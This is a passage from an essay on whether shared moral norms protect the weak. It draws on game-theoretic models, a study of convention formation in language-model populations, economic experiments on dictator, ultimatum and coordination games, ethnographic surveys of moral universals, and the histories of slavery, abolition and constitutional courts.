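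A weak agent who can easily find other partners is like a worker with plenty of other job offers. Suppose a strong agent offers her 4 out of 10. If she can find a partner who will split 10 equally, and loses only 5 per cent of her share while looking, she can expect 4.75 by leaving, so the strong agent has to offer at least that much to keep her. As finding a partner gets easier, the least she will accept approaches 5.

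This is probably the most encouraging result for the weak in any of these models, because it doesn't require the strong to care about fairness. But the weak must be useful partners, have other partners available and be able to leave unharmed. Neither Hume's powerless creatures nor the weaker neighbour at the well could meet all these conditions.

Being able to change groups can help in much the same way. O'Connor's survey describes a model by Popa and colleagues in which agents can adopt the other group's label. Unequal norms can't last in this model because agents in the losing group switch to the winning one. The powerful therefore gain from having markers that others can't copy. In a related model, Bright and colleagues found that powerful groups learn to pay attention to markers that are clear and hard to change. They argue that this helps explain why race has been a basis for oppression.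 It may also help explain why the division between people and hens has lasted, since hens can't take on human markers.

### Agents that infer motives

The agents in these models respond to what others do without inferring their motives. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced an agent that does infer motives, the Bayesian Reciprocator, in *Evolving General Cooperation with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2025). It infers the preferences and beliefs that best explain others' behavior, then values another agent's payoff to the extent that it believes that agent is cooperating in the same way.

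Suppose a Bayesian Reciprocator can give up 1 to give another agent 3. If it weighs the other's gain by its confidence that the other is also a reciprocator, it will help whenever that confidence is above one-third. It can apply what it learns to games it has never played, whereas a simple rule such as "copy your partner's last move" may not fit a new game. In an evolutionary competition, the Bayesian Reciprocator did better than such rules and sustained cooperation in a wider range of conditions. It cooperated both with agents it met repeatedly and with agents it had only seen interact with others.

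This lends some support to the idea that agents who think about each other's minds can cooperate without a specific agreement. But the Bayesian Reciprocator's concern for others is conditional. Weak agents can earn it if they are able to return favours, but agents that can never cooperate are excluded, as they are in Gauthier's theory.

### Populations of language models

Researchers have recently begun to run such experiments with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, instead of agents that follow a fixed learning rule. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli randomly paired models within groups of 24 to 200. Each model in a pair chose a name from a list, and both scored points if they chose the same one. The models had a record of only their own recent encounters and weren't told that they belonged to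 a larger group. Even so, whole groups came to use the same name.

Some names won more often than they would by chance, even when the models had shown no preference for them before their first encounter. The preference developed as they met different partners and built up different memories. The result held when the researchers changed the instructions or the names. This matters for Critch's guessing game because everyone in it answers separately. If language models behaved the same way with moral questions, testing each model alone wouldn't reliably show which norm a group would adopt.

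The experiment is better evidence for convergence in general than for convergence between very different minds, because the agents in each group were copies of one model and had learned from the same text. It also did not test whether the weak would be protected, since both partners gained equally from choosing the same name and neither had any power over the other.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a new name. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group adopted the new name too. The number needed varied between models and depended on which name the group was already using. A determined minority could in principle overturn an unfair norm in the same way. But the researchers programmed these agents never to give in, whereas a weak agent that holds out loses until enough others join it.

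## Experiments with people: matching moral verdicts and bargaining from unequal positions

Critch reports no figures for his guessing game, but economists have run a similar one with human participants. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) paid people for guessing how others would judge an act. They wanted to measure social norms separately from behaviour, and then test whether those norms could predict what a different group of people would do.

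### Paying people to match verdicts

The 199 raters, recruited at three American universities, read about someone who had to choose among several actions. They rated each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in the session. Raters gained nothing by giving their own opinion if they expected others to disagree. The scale had no neutral midpoint, because that would have been a focal point.

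The situations were versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, one person (the dictator) has $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has nothing and no say. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions. The table shows the sum of the two "inappropriate" ratings for some of these divisions.

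| Final division (dictator, other person) | Called inappropriate when the dictator starts with $10 | Called inappropriate when both start with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| **$10, $0** | 92% | 96% |
| **$8, $2** | 86% | 95% |
| **$7, $3** | 70% | 81% |
| **$6, $4** | 33% | 58% |
| **$5, $5** | 3% | 0% |
| **$0, $10** | 39% | 46% |

The raters agreed closely about selfish and equal divisions, but much less about giving everything away. Two people picked at random from those who rated the standard game would have chosen the same one of the four ratings about 71 per cent of the time for an even split, 69 per cent for keeping everything, and 30 per cent for giving everything away. Ratings picked at random would match 25 per cent of the time.

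Most raters thought it appropriate to give a stranger $4 of $10 in one version, but inappropriate to take $1 from a stranger who had $5 in the other, although both choices end in the same $6 and $4 division. This fits Critch's expectation that people will easily agree to condemn theft. The norm also protected what the weaker person already had more strongly than it supported her claim to a share, so it does less for someone who starts with nothing than for someone who starts with half.

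### From verdicts to behaviour

Krupka and Weber then had other students play the two games for real. Each dictator went alone into a corridor, moved dollar bills between two envelopes and left one envelope in a box for the other person. In the standard game, 16 of 52 dictators left nothing, although more than 90 per cent of raters had called this inappropriate. Only 12 gave half or more. Critch allows for a gap between recognizing a norm and adhering to it, and here the gap was large even with $10 at stake.

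The ratings were more useful for predicting how behaviour would change between the two versions. Krupka and Weber assumed that people care about money and about doing what others consider appropriate, and estimated how much weight the dictators gave to each:

**value of an action = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × appropriateness**

Appropriateness is the average rating, from −1 to 1. In the standard game, a dictator who keeps everything instead of splitting evenly gains $5, which adds 3.28 in this formula. But appropriateness falls from 0.87 to −0.80, which subtracts 3.10, so keeping everything scores slightly higher. In the bully game, the gain is the same, but the fall in appropriateness subtracts 3.40, so the even split scores higher.

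The formula gives average tendencies, and individual choices vary around them. Excluding the few dictators who gave away more than half, 17 per cent split evenly in the standard game and 37 per cent in the bully game. Intermediate amounts were less common in the bully game, as expected from the ratings, because taking even a little from the other person looked bad. On these estimates, dictators would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

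The same method helped explain two puzzling results from earlier experiments. In one, sharing fell by about half when dictators could decline to play and leave with $10, without the other person ever learning that there had been a game. Raters gave leaving this way −0.07, compared with −0.80 for keeping everything in the standard game, though the other person got nothing either way. The norm put much less pressure on dictators who could avoid facing the people who might have asked for a share.

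In the other experiment, dictators with $5 to divide could also take $1 from the other person. People rated sharing nothing at −0.75 when taking was impossible, but at −0.26 when the dictator could have taken money and didn't. Sharing nothing looked more acceptable when the dictator could have done something worse. If people judge the neighbour with the drill in the same way, his drilling may seem moderate if they know he could have blown up the well.

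### Norms or any obvious answer?

People paid to match each other might use anything that stands out, even if it has nothing to do with morality. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by putting cartoon faces beside the four ratings, from a frown for "very socially inappropriate" to a smile for "very socially appropriate". In one version the smile was larger than the other faces. In a pilot study where people only had to pick the same face as most others, 88 per cent picked the large smile.

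The faces had much less influence on moral ratings. In the main experiment, with 773 people, the large smile did not make raters more approving of selfishness. Sixty-two per cent called giving nothing "very socially inappropriate" without the faces, and 65 per cent with them. But the share who called it "very socially appropriate" to give away all $10 rose from 37 to 52 per cent. Raters already disagreed about this act without the faces, so an irrelevant smile could influence their answers.

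Fallucchi and Nosenzo's published version, *The coordinating power of social norms* (2022), reports two series of experiments with more than 3,000 people and similarly concludes that the method is robust, especially where people already have clear expectations about what others will call appropriate. This supports the idea that moral agreement needs a base case. Where people lack one, paying them to agree may produce an answer that reveals little about their morals.

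A more serious worry for the weak is that the strong might settle on a verdict that suits them. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) had 76 students in Maastricht play the dictator game for €10 and then rate the dictator's options. Dictators earned a prize for matching another dictator's rating, and recipients for matching another recipient's. The dictators could therefore have settled on a lenient standard without guessing what recipients thought.

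They did not. Eighty-nine per cent of dictators called keeping everything "very socially inappropriate", as did 84 per cent of recipients and 84 per cent of a separate group of spectators. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, though with only 38 people in each group the experiment could have missed small ones. The dictators had also held their power for only a few minutes and knew they had got it by chance.

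Asking people for their own opinion gives a less reassuring result. Erkut and colleagues contrast their findings with an experiment in which people changed their private views of what was fair to suit what they had done. Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, found a similar bias even when they asked about other people's verdicts, if they did not pay for accuracy. Participants did a task and then rated a rule that would pay people according to relative performance. Those the rule favoured rated it as more appropriate than those it penalized did. This gap disappeared when the experimenters paid participants for matching the most common rating.

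The strong may therefore know what others would call fair, and say so when they have a reason to be accurate, but in ordinary life they usually have no such reason. A landowner who will keep more water if he persuades himself that drilling is fair has a motive to judge wrongly.

### When one side gains more from agreeing

Everyone in these rating games gets the same prize for matching, whatever the shared answer is. Real norms usually suit some people better than others, and Schelling also tried a game with unequal prizes. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people to imagine choosing heads or tails without communicating. If both players chose heads, player A would get $3 and player B $2. If both chose tails, the amounts would be reversed. If their choices differed, neither would get anything.

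Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 in B's. Since most A's chose heads, a B could expect to win about $1.45 by choosing heads and about 82 cents by holding out for tails. The B's therefore did best by following the focal point, heads, even though it favoured the A's. Random pairs of A's and B's would have matched 58 per cent of the time, whereas if everyone had held out for $3, nobody would have won anything.

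A harsher version had three players, A, B and C, who each wrote the three letters in some order. If all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Alphabetical order was the obvious choice. Nine of 12 A's chose it, as did 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's, even though it would give the C's only $1. The C's had no better way of getting anything. People can therefore reach genuine agreement on an order simply because each loser expects the others to settle on it.

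Schelling's samples were small and his prizes imaginary. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that such agreement could be fragile. In one game, two people chose between X and Y and won money only if they matched. When matching on either option paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X. The experimenters then made X slightly better for Player 2 and Y slightly better for Player 1. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random pair would match.

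| Extra prize for the favoured player | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| **10 cents** | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| **$1** | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| **$5** | 36% | 60% | 47% |

With a difference of only 10 cents, people matched answers less often than if they had tossed coins. Most chose the answer that favoured the other player, which seems overly considerate, and so failed to match. When the difference was $1 or $5, they failed to match because most chose the answer that favoured themselves. Crawford and colleagues suggested that people were reasoning only a few levels deep about what the other would do, as level-k models assume.

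They found the same weakness in a game about meeting at one of two Chicago skyscrapers. According to the instructions in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, students only had to imagine playing this game with another student. However, real and larger prizes may not help much. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (2015) reports that raising the prize made people more likely to choose the obvious label when both sides gained equally from matching, but made no difference when one side gained more.

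Andrea Isoni and colleagues tested focal points under more favourable conditions in bargaining experiments published in 2013. Two players saw a table on a screen with a base for each player and several discs worth money. Each secretly claimed some discs. If they claimed different discs, both kept what they had claimed, but if any claims overlapped, neither got anything. The discs' positions didn't affect their value, yet players tended to claim the discs nearest their own base. They did so even when this gave one of them more than the other, although the cue was less reliable when their interests conflicted.

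So whether unequal gains prevent agreement depends partly on how the choice looks and how strongly one answer stands out. Most of these experiments also allow little or no discussion. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that researchers often limit communication and have people play only once to keep better control. Two neighbours who could talk might find a compromise that silent players would miss.

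The problem doesn't arise for the convergence argument when people only name a verdict, but it does when they have to live by it. A shared norm that burdens one side much more than the other is less effective at bringing them together than one that suits both equally, and when it does, the less favoured side may simply be giving way.

### With and without the power to refuse

The ultimatum game is a dictator game in which the recipient can refuse the proposer's offer, leaving both with nothing. Recipients often refuse low offers, even when they will never meet the proposer again.

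Comparing the two games gives a rough measure of how much this power raises offers. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from ultimatum games and found an average offer of about 40 per cent. Recipients refused about 16 per cent of offers. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined more than 600 versions of the dictator game and found that dictators gave about 28 per cent on average, and more than a third gave nothing.

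On these averages, recipients with a veto were offered about 12 percentage points more than recipients without one were given. The comparison isn't exact, because the two analyses cover different people and procedures. But even a selfish proposer has reason to offer more when the recipient has a veto. Suppose recipients always accept 40 out of 100 but refuse half of all offers of 20. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60, while one who offers 20 keeps 40 on average.

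The 28 per cent that powerless recipients got is harder to explain by bargaining, because they had nothing to bargain with. It supports Gintis's view, against Binmore's, that many people will share at their own expense. But this sharing depends heavily on the setting. In 2002, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren compared dictators who had simply been given money with dictators who had earned it by answering test questions. Fewer than one in five of the first group gave nothing, compared with at least 70 per cent of the second. When the earners also knew that not even the experimenters could identify them, about 95 per cent gave nothing.

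Powerful people seldom think of their advantages as a windfall. The neighbour who saved for years to buy his drill is probably more like the dictators who earned their money than those who were given it by an experimenter, so an average taken from the second group would overstate his generosity.

Recipients with a little power may do worse than those with none. In experiments published in 2008, Michel Handgraaf and colleagues weakened the recipient's veto in steps. Suppose a refusal cuts both payoffs by a tenth instead of reducing them to zero. A recipient who turns down 20 out of 100 then gets 18, while the proposer gets 72 instead of 80, so the threat to refuse is weak. Proposers offered less as the veto weakened, which is what bargaining theory predicts. But when recipients had no power at all, offers went up again, apparently because proposers then felt responsible for them.

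Recipients did not expect this. They preferred a little power to none, and thought it would get them more. The result gives some support to Hume, who thought that compassion would restrain us towards creatures too weak to resist. It also suggests that people may try to beat a weak rival but look after someone who is helpless. These proposers gave up very little by being kind, so it is unclear whether they would still have looked after the helpless if they had much more to gain by not doing so.

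### Bargaining with unequal alternatives

A veto is a crude form of power, and most bargainers also differ in how well they could manage without a deal. Hauser and colleagues fixed how people shared the common pot in their experiment on inequality, but Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich let people bargain over the shares in an experiment published in 2013. Both players knew the sum to be divided and what each would get without an agreement. These disagreement payoffs were unequal and changed from round to round.

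For people who care only about their own money and don't mind risk, Nash's rule predicts that raising a player's disagreement payoff by 10 adds 5 to that player's share.

Real agreements moved in the direction the theory predicted, but by much less. This was true whether the players made a single simultaneous demand or bargained more freely, and for both sums of money tested, one four times as large as the other. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that a dislike of risk could not explain the result if people cared only about their own payoffs. Some concern for the other player's payoff could explain it.

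The weaker side therefore did better than Nash's rule predicts, though still worse than it would have done with an equal alternative. An even split may have been a focal point that kept the terms from fully reflecting the balance of power. An experiment of an hour or two cannot show whether this pull towards equality would fade over the years, as Binmore expected.

### Whether moral judgement follows power

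Arthur Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman tested whether ordinary moral judgement gives the weak a standard to appeal to that power has not shaped. In five experiments with 3,025 Americans, they described everyday situations in which one of two people could do something unpleasant that would benefit both. One of the two needed an agreement more, or would be worse off without one.

In a case of this kind, two flatmates might have a blocked kitchen drain that either could clear. One usually eats at work, but the other cooks at home every night and can't wait long. According to bargaining theory, the one who cooks is likely to end up clearing it. The question is whether people would also think less of her for telling the other flatmate to do it.

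Participants generally judged the same request, or the same refusal, to be less morally appropriate when it came from the person in the weaker position, who had more to lose by walking away. Their judgments seemed to depend only on which person had more bargaining power, not on how much more.

A kinder explanation may be that people think whoever benefits most from a chore should do it. The person with the greater need for an agreement often gains more from it too, so this principle would favour the strong in these cases without treating strength as a reason. But the verdicts would be much the same, and the flatmate with the drain problem would have as little moral support for her complaint.

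The finding casts some doubt on the hope that asking people for verdicts, instead of letting them bargain, will keep power from influencing the answer. If most people lean slightly towards excusing whoever has the better alternative, and they had to match one another's verdicts, the recursion would strengthen that lean. Le Pargneux and Cushman asked for people's own judgements and did not pay them to match, so nobody knows whether this would happen. Judgements about everyday chores also don't show how people would judge the strong for ruining someone, and the raters in the dictator game readily condemned those who took everything.

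### Stakes, anonymity and shared culture

Nearly all of these experiments involve sums that the participants could easily do without. Krupka and Weber found that estimates based on $10 games predicted too much fairness in $5 games, and they expected much higher stakes to need different weights again. Their formula, applied unchanged to larger sums, implies that almost nobody would split $100 evenly, because the extra $50 would outweigh any concern for appropriateness. But some people do share sums of that size, so the amount they will sacrifice for a norm must grow with the stakes. These experiments don't measure how much it grows when a farm or a country is at stake.

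Higher stakes can also make people less able to refuse a low offer. In a study published in 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest of which was worth months of local wages. People were less likely to refuse the same percentage when the sum was larger, and at the highest stakes they hardly ever refused. Someone who will turn down $2 out of $10 to punish an insult may be unable to turn down 20% of six months' pay, just as the weak neighbour can't refuse water for long.

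Krupka and Weber's results are harder to interpret because the experiment's setting could have biased them in either direction. The dictators knew that nobody could trace their choice, so they had no reputation to protect and no neighbours to shun them afterwards, pressures that might have made them fairer. But the recipients were their classmates, and dictators from smaller classes tended to give more. A powerful stranger in a distant city, with neither neighbours nor classmates to consider, might give less.

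The recipients were also never in danger. Even in the bully game, someone who lost all $5 still left with the $2 fee for taking part. Researchers could not ethically allow one participant to ruin another, so the experiments leave out the threats that matter most to people without power. Researchers also assign power at random and take it back within the hour, so dictators have little time to start feeling entitled to it.

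The convergence may depend on what the participants have in common. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied students at an American university, some born in the United States and some abroad. The students rated how appropriate it was to leave various tips for a $10 lunch, or to arrive early or late for a meeting. Each student tried to match the ratings of other students at the university in one round, and those of people born in the same country as them in another. The ratings changed with the group, in ways that fitted independent descriptions of each group's customs, such as travellers' guides to tipping.

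This is good evidence that people can keep track of several populations and work out a different Schelling answer for each, as Critch thinks they should. It is much weaker evidence that all of them share an answer. Students who agree that it is bad to keep $10 have grown up with money, strangers and rules about sharing, often in the same country. Everyone in these experiments, including the powerless recipients, could read the instructions and understand what the others were being asked. Hens and infants can't take part in an experiment that pays people to match verdicts, even if the participants are asked about them.

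## The record of human societies: shared norms and the treatment of the weak

Human societies have been settling on norms for thousands of years, with far more at stake than in any experiment. Anthropologists and historians have recorded many of these norms. Their records are better evidence than experiments about whether groups with different histories reach similar norms, and about what happened to the people who had no say in them.

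### Seven norms in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that people everywhere would call all seven good.

Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are close studies of particular societies. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Someone who didn't know the hypothesis then coded the relevant paragraphs again.

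Of 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies. They listed words connected with each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and counted how often these words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to estimate from the word counts which values each society held. The table gives the share of societies in which each method found each value.

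| Behaviour | By hand, 60 societies | By word count, the same 60 | By word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helping kin** | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| **Helping one's group** | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| **Returning favours and injuries** | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| **Being brave** | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| **Deferring to superiors** | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| **Dividing disputed resources** | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| **Respecting possession** | 90% | 85% | 76% |

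The gaps in the first column don't show that the other societies lacked the value. Ethnographers wrote about morals when the subject happened to come up, and Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive.

But silence in the record also weakens the claim that there are no counterexamples. The researchers found statements about dividing disputed resources in only nine societies. Even if one society in five thought dividing them was bad, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of the nine did. The evidence on property is much stronger, because it comes from 54 societies. The coding was also generous, since it counted an ethnographer's use of the phrase "property rights" as approval.

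The computer study adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its method doesn't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". It matched the hand coding about 80 per cent of the time, but most paragraphs don't mention any given value, so a program that marked family absent from every paragraph would have been right 94 per cent of the time. For family, the method found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that the human coders had marked, along with 469 that they had not. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that it overestimates how common the values are, but argue that it probably does so by about the same amount everywhere, so the 196 new societies are likely to resemble the original 60.

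### Common descent and borrowing

Sixty societies that agree may provide fewer than sixty independent pieces of evidence, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. *Parasites and politics* explains that if several societies got a custom from the same source, they are duplicate copies of one result. Neighbours also borrow customs from each other. *Neighbours and relatives* gives the example that countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, because both are concentrated in northern Europe.

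Curry and colleagues used a sample that anthropologists had designed to reduce this problem, but they accept that the sample doesn't remove it. According to *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory*, ignoring common ancestry produces more errors even in samples designed this way.

Borrowing matters a great deal for the convergence argument, which predicts that groups will arrive at the same norms separately, but less for whether people now share these norms. Even two peoples who had never met would have in common a human body, a long childhood and ancestors who lived in groups. Their agreement would be good evidence about human beings but weak evidence about Critch's cosmic population, most of whose members have none of these traits.

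### Whom the seven norms protect

Some of these norms clearly help the weak. The coders counted caring for a frail relative as helping kin, for example, and infants could hardly survive without the norm of helping kin. But these norms protect people as members of a family or group, so they do little for a stranger who has neither.

Two of the seven norms can work against the weak by helping those on top keep their position. In the theory, deferring to superiors avoids fights by having the weaker party give way to the stronger. Respect for possession, like Robert Sugden's rule of fighting only for what one already holds, leaves things with whoever has them. Even fairness depends on power in this theory, as it does in the long run in Binmore's, because people divide a disputed resource according to their bargaining strength.

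The theory has no separate category for sparing the helpless. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, suggested that someone who punched a person anywhere in the world would have a lot to answer for. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic moral violation. They expect people to condemn it when it undermines cooperation, approve of it as punishment, and treat it as neutral in some conflicts between groups.

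Who counts as a victim of theft also varies. The coders looked for disapproval of stealing "from your group at least", so a society that raided outsiders but never robbed its own members would count as respecting property. The study therefore can't settle Critch's dispute with the commenter who thought raiders would call stealing from outsiders good.

Alfano and colleagues found several societies that admired some thefts. They think bravery competed with respect for property in these cases. That explanation fits a group of Greek shepherds, who admired the courage of an animal thief who wasn't caught but didn't think it excused the crime. It fits the Bedouin less well. According to one ethnographer, they didn't consider taking an enemy's cattle robbery and were proud of it.

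The two studies also can't show whether everyone within a society agreed. The archive describes the morals of whole societies and doesn't allow comparisons between rich and poor, men and women, or majorities and minorities. If slaves thought slavery was theft, an ethnographer who talked mainly to their owners might never have heard it.

### Slavery among people who condemned theft

*Slavery and Social Death* (1982), by the sociologist Orlando Patterson, is the best-known comparative study of slavery. Its statistics come from the 66 slaveholding societies in a sample of 186 that anthropologists had chosen to represent the world's cultures. Only about a third of the sample held slaves, but many of the societies that didn't were small. Nielsen writes in *The Unimagined Good* (2026) that every large civilization on record has had slaves.

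Patterson argued that slaves differed from other people at the bottom of society because their masters had cut them off from the ties they were born into. They had no recognized claim on their parents or children, no honour of their own, and no protection from violence except what their masters allowed. Slavery therefore took away most of what the seven norms provide. A duty to help kin is little use to a woman whose kin nobody recognizes, and respect for possession supports her master's claim to own her.

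People could therefore hold these norms sincerely and still keep slaves. Curry and colleagues found six of the seven values among the Akan and the Hausa of West Africa, and five among the Tlingit of the north Pacific coast. All three peoples held slaves. Curry and colleagues noted that nearly every society respected property, but that societies differed over what people could own, which sometimes included "each other".

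The laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, express concern for the weak but also allow slavery. As Nielsen recounts, Hammurabi says in the prologue that the gods chose him so "that the strong might not oppress the weak". In the epilogue, he promises justice to widows and orphans. King Urukagina of Lagash had made a similar promise about 600 years earlier.

Some of the 282 provisions protected the weak. A man who couldn't pay a debt might hand over his wife or children to work for the creditor, but the creditor had to free them after three years. The laws on theft were severe. Someone who stole an ox had to repay ten times its value if it belonged to a commoner, and thirty times if it belonged to a temple or the palace. A thief who couldn't pay was put to death.

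The same laws treated slaves as goods. A free man who blinded another man of the highest rank lost his own eye. If he blinded a commoner he paid a fixed sum in silver, and if he blinded a slave he paid half the slave's price. Anyone who hid a runaway slave could be executed, and anyone who brought one back earned two shekels of silver. Under these laws, the norm against taking what belongs to others made it a crime to help a slave escape.

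Hammurabi's code thus failed slaves both in whose interests it counted and in what it allowed. Slaves needed other people to stop regarding them as property. Better reasoning about the norm against theft would not have helped them much, because the Babylonians had no doubt that theft was bad.

### An argument that few people took up

Some people did object to slavery. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle mentions thinkers who held that it was unjust because it rested only on force, but he went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. In AD 379, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa gave what Nielsen calls the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. Gregory argued that God made human beings in his own image, so nobody could have the authority to buy or sell them.

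Gregory's argument takes one sentence, and most of his listeners already accepted its premise. Yet it started no movement, and Augustine, a far more influential theologian, still treated slavery as a consequence of sin. A short argument was evidently not enough to make people expect others to accept it, let alone to make them give up their slaves. Critch's short arguments appeal to what a civilization needs to survive. Gregory's lacked this advantage, because slaveholding civilizations had survived very well.

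The insurance argument should have had some force in the ancient world, where free people often became slaves by losing a war. It did have some, but it mostly helped insiders. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks, partly because they risk being enslaved by foreigners. Islamic law forbade the enslavement of free Muslims, and by the late Middle Ages Christians in much of western Europe had largely stopped enslaving one another. Muslims and Christians both went on enslaving outsiders. These rules protected insiders from the danger they feared most and left outsiders unprotected, and the line between believers and unbelievers was clear enough to last for centuries.

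### Whether abolition was likely

Legal ownership of people has since ended everywhere. If abolition was bound to happen, it would be good evidence that moral agreement eventually protects the weak. But if it depended on a few unlikely events, the same societies might have kept slavery much longer.

Some historians have looked for causes that would have led to abolition sooner or later. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies became less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), with evidence that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

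Christopher Leslie Brown emphasized the role of chance in the rise of British abolitionism in *Moral Capital* (2006). Many people in eighteenth-century Britain disliked slavery but did not try to end it. Brown argued that losing the American colonies made the British anxious about their moral standing, which gave a small group of campaigners an opportunity they might otherwise never have had. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on this work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition might well not have happened.

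Brown's account explains the timing in Britain better than it shows what would have happened without these campaigners. Another movement might have arisen fifty years later. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802, so a society could accept the argument and later abandon it.

Later abolitions don't settle the question, because they were not independent of one another. Britain used treaties, money and its navy to push other countries into giving up the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign had cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Many countries therefore adopted the same norm partly because one powerful country had adopted it first, which is Galton's problem again.

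The campaign is also hard to explain as bargaining or insurance. Enslaved Africans had little to offer Britain in return, and the British had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves. Many supporters seem to have cared about the victims.

Enslaved people also made slavery more dangerous to maintain by rebelling. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, they rose in 1791, defeated the army that Napoleon sent against them, and founded an independent state in 1804. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica in 1831, less than two years before the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire. Parliament had come to agree that owning people was wrong, but it still respected the owners' property claims. It paid them £20 million in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had owned.

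### Courts as insurance for politicians

The insurance argument has had a more direct test in politics. Many governments have given courts the power to overrule them, even though a government with a secure majority can do more without such a court. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg proposed that politicians who expect to lose office want a court that will protect them from the next government, and accept that it will also restrain them while they are in power.

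Ginsburg compared Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. When South Korean politicians wrote a new constitution in 1987, three of their leaders had a real chance of becoming president. The winner of the next election got only about 37 per cent of the vote. The constitution's drafters created a strong constitutional court that ordinary citizens could petition. In Taiwan, where one party had long dominated, the court began with much less freedom to act against the government.

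In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg tested the theory in Eastern Europe by comparing the design of constitutional courts with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. The theory predicts weaker courts where one party is dominant, because that party sees less need for protection.

In *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) studied 204 countries between 1781 and 2011 to find out what led countries to adopt constitutional review, the power of a court or similar body to strike down laws that break the constitution. Their statistical model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for the influence of one country on another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove adoption, but no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the international spread of norms did.

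Mexico is a clear example of the theory. The Institutional Revolutionary Party had governed for decades, and the courts did as it wished. *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* describes how President Ernesto Zedillo gave the Supreme Court more independence and more power to review laws in 1994. His party had begun to lose control of state and local politics and could no longer be sure of keeping the national government. It lost the presidency in 2000.

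*Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts* studied 172 countries from 1947 to 2019 and found that an international body, the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, had done much to spread specialized constitutional courts. This partly conflicts with Ginsburg and Versteeg's result on the spread of norms. But the finding concerns the type of court a country chooses, and a government could want a court as insurance and still take foreign advice about which type to set up.

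A more serious challenge to the insurance theory concerns how courts behave once they exist. In 2010 the political scientist Maria Popova published a comparison of election disputes in Russia and Ukraine. The theory would predict more independent courts in Ukraine, where politics was more competitive. Popova found that Ukrainian politicians put more pressure on the courts, because a politician in a close race has more to gain from a friendly judge today. The fear of losing can make people want fair courts, but it can also lead them to interfere with those courts in order to win.

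### Rivals who change places

Even where the theory holds, it explains restraint only between rivals who can expect to change places. A governing party may be in opposition within five years, facing the same people it now governs. In the insurance argument's terms, the party has a high chance of meeting someone stronger, so it has reason to keep the court, and its rivals have a similar reason. This gives neither side a reason to protect those with no prospect of governing, such as a slave in Babylon or a hen.

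People without power may still benefit. A party that wants protection for its future members may have to write rights in general terms, and a court that hears citizens' complaints can help people no politician had in mind. How much it helps them depends on who counts as a citizen and which rights the court enforces. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, the United States Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories. The court used its independence from Congress to protect slaveholders' property.

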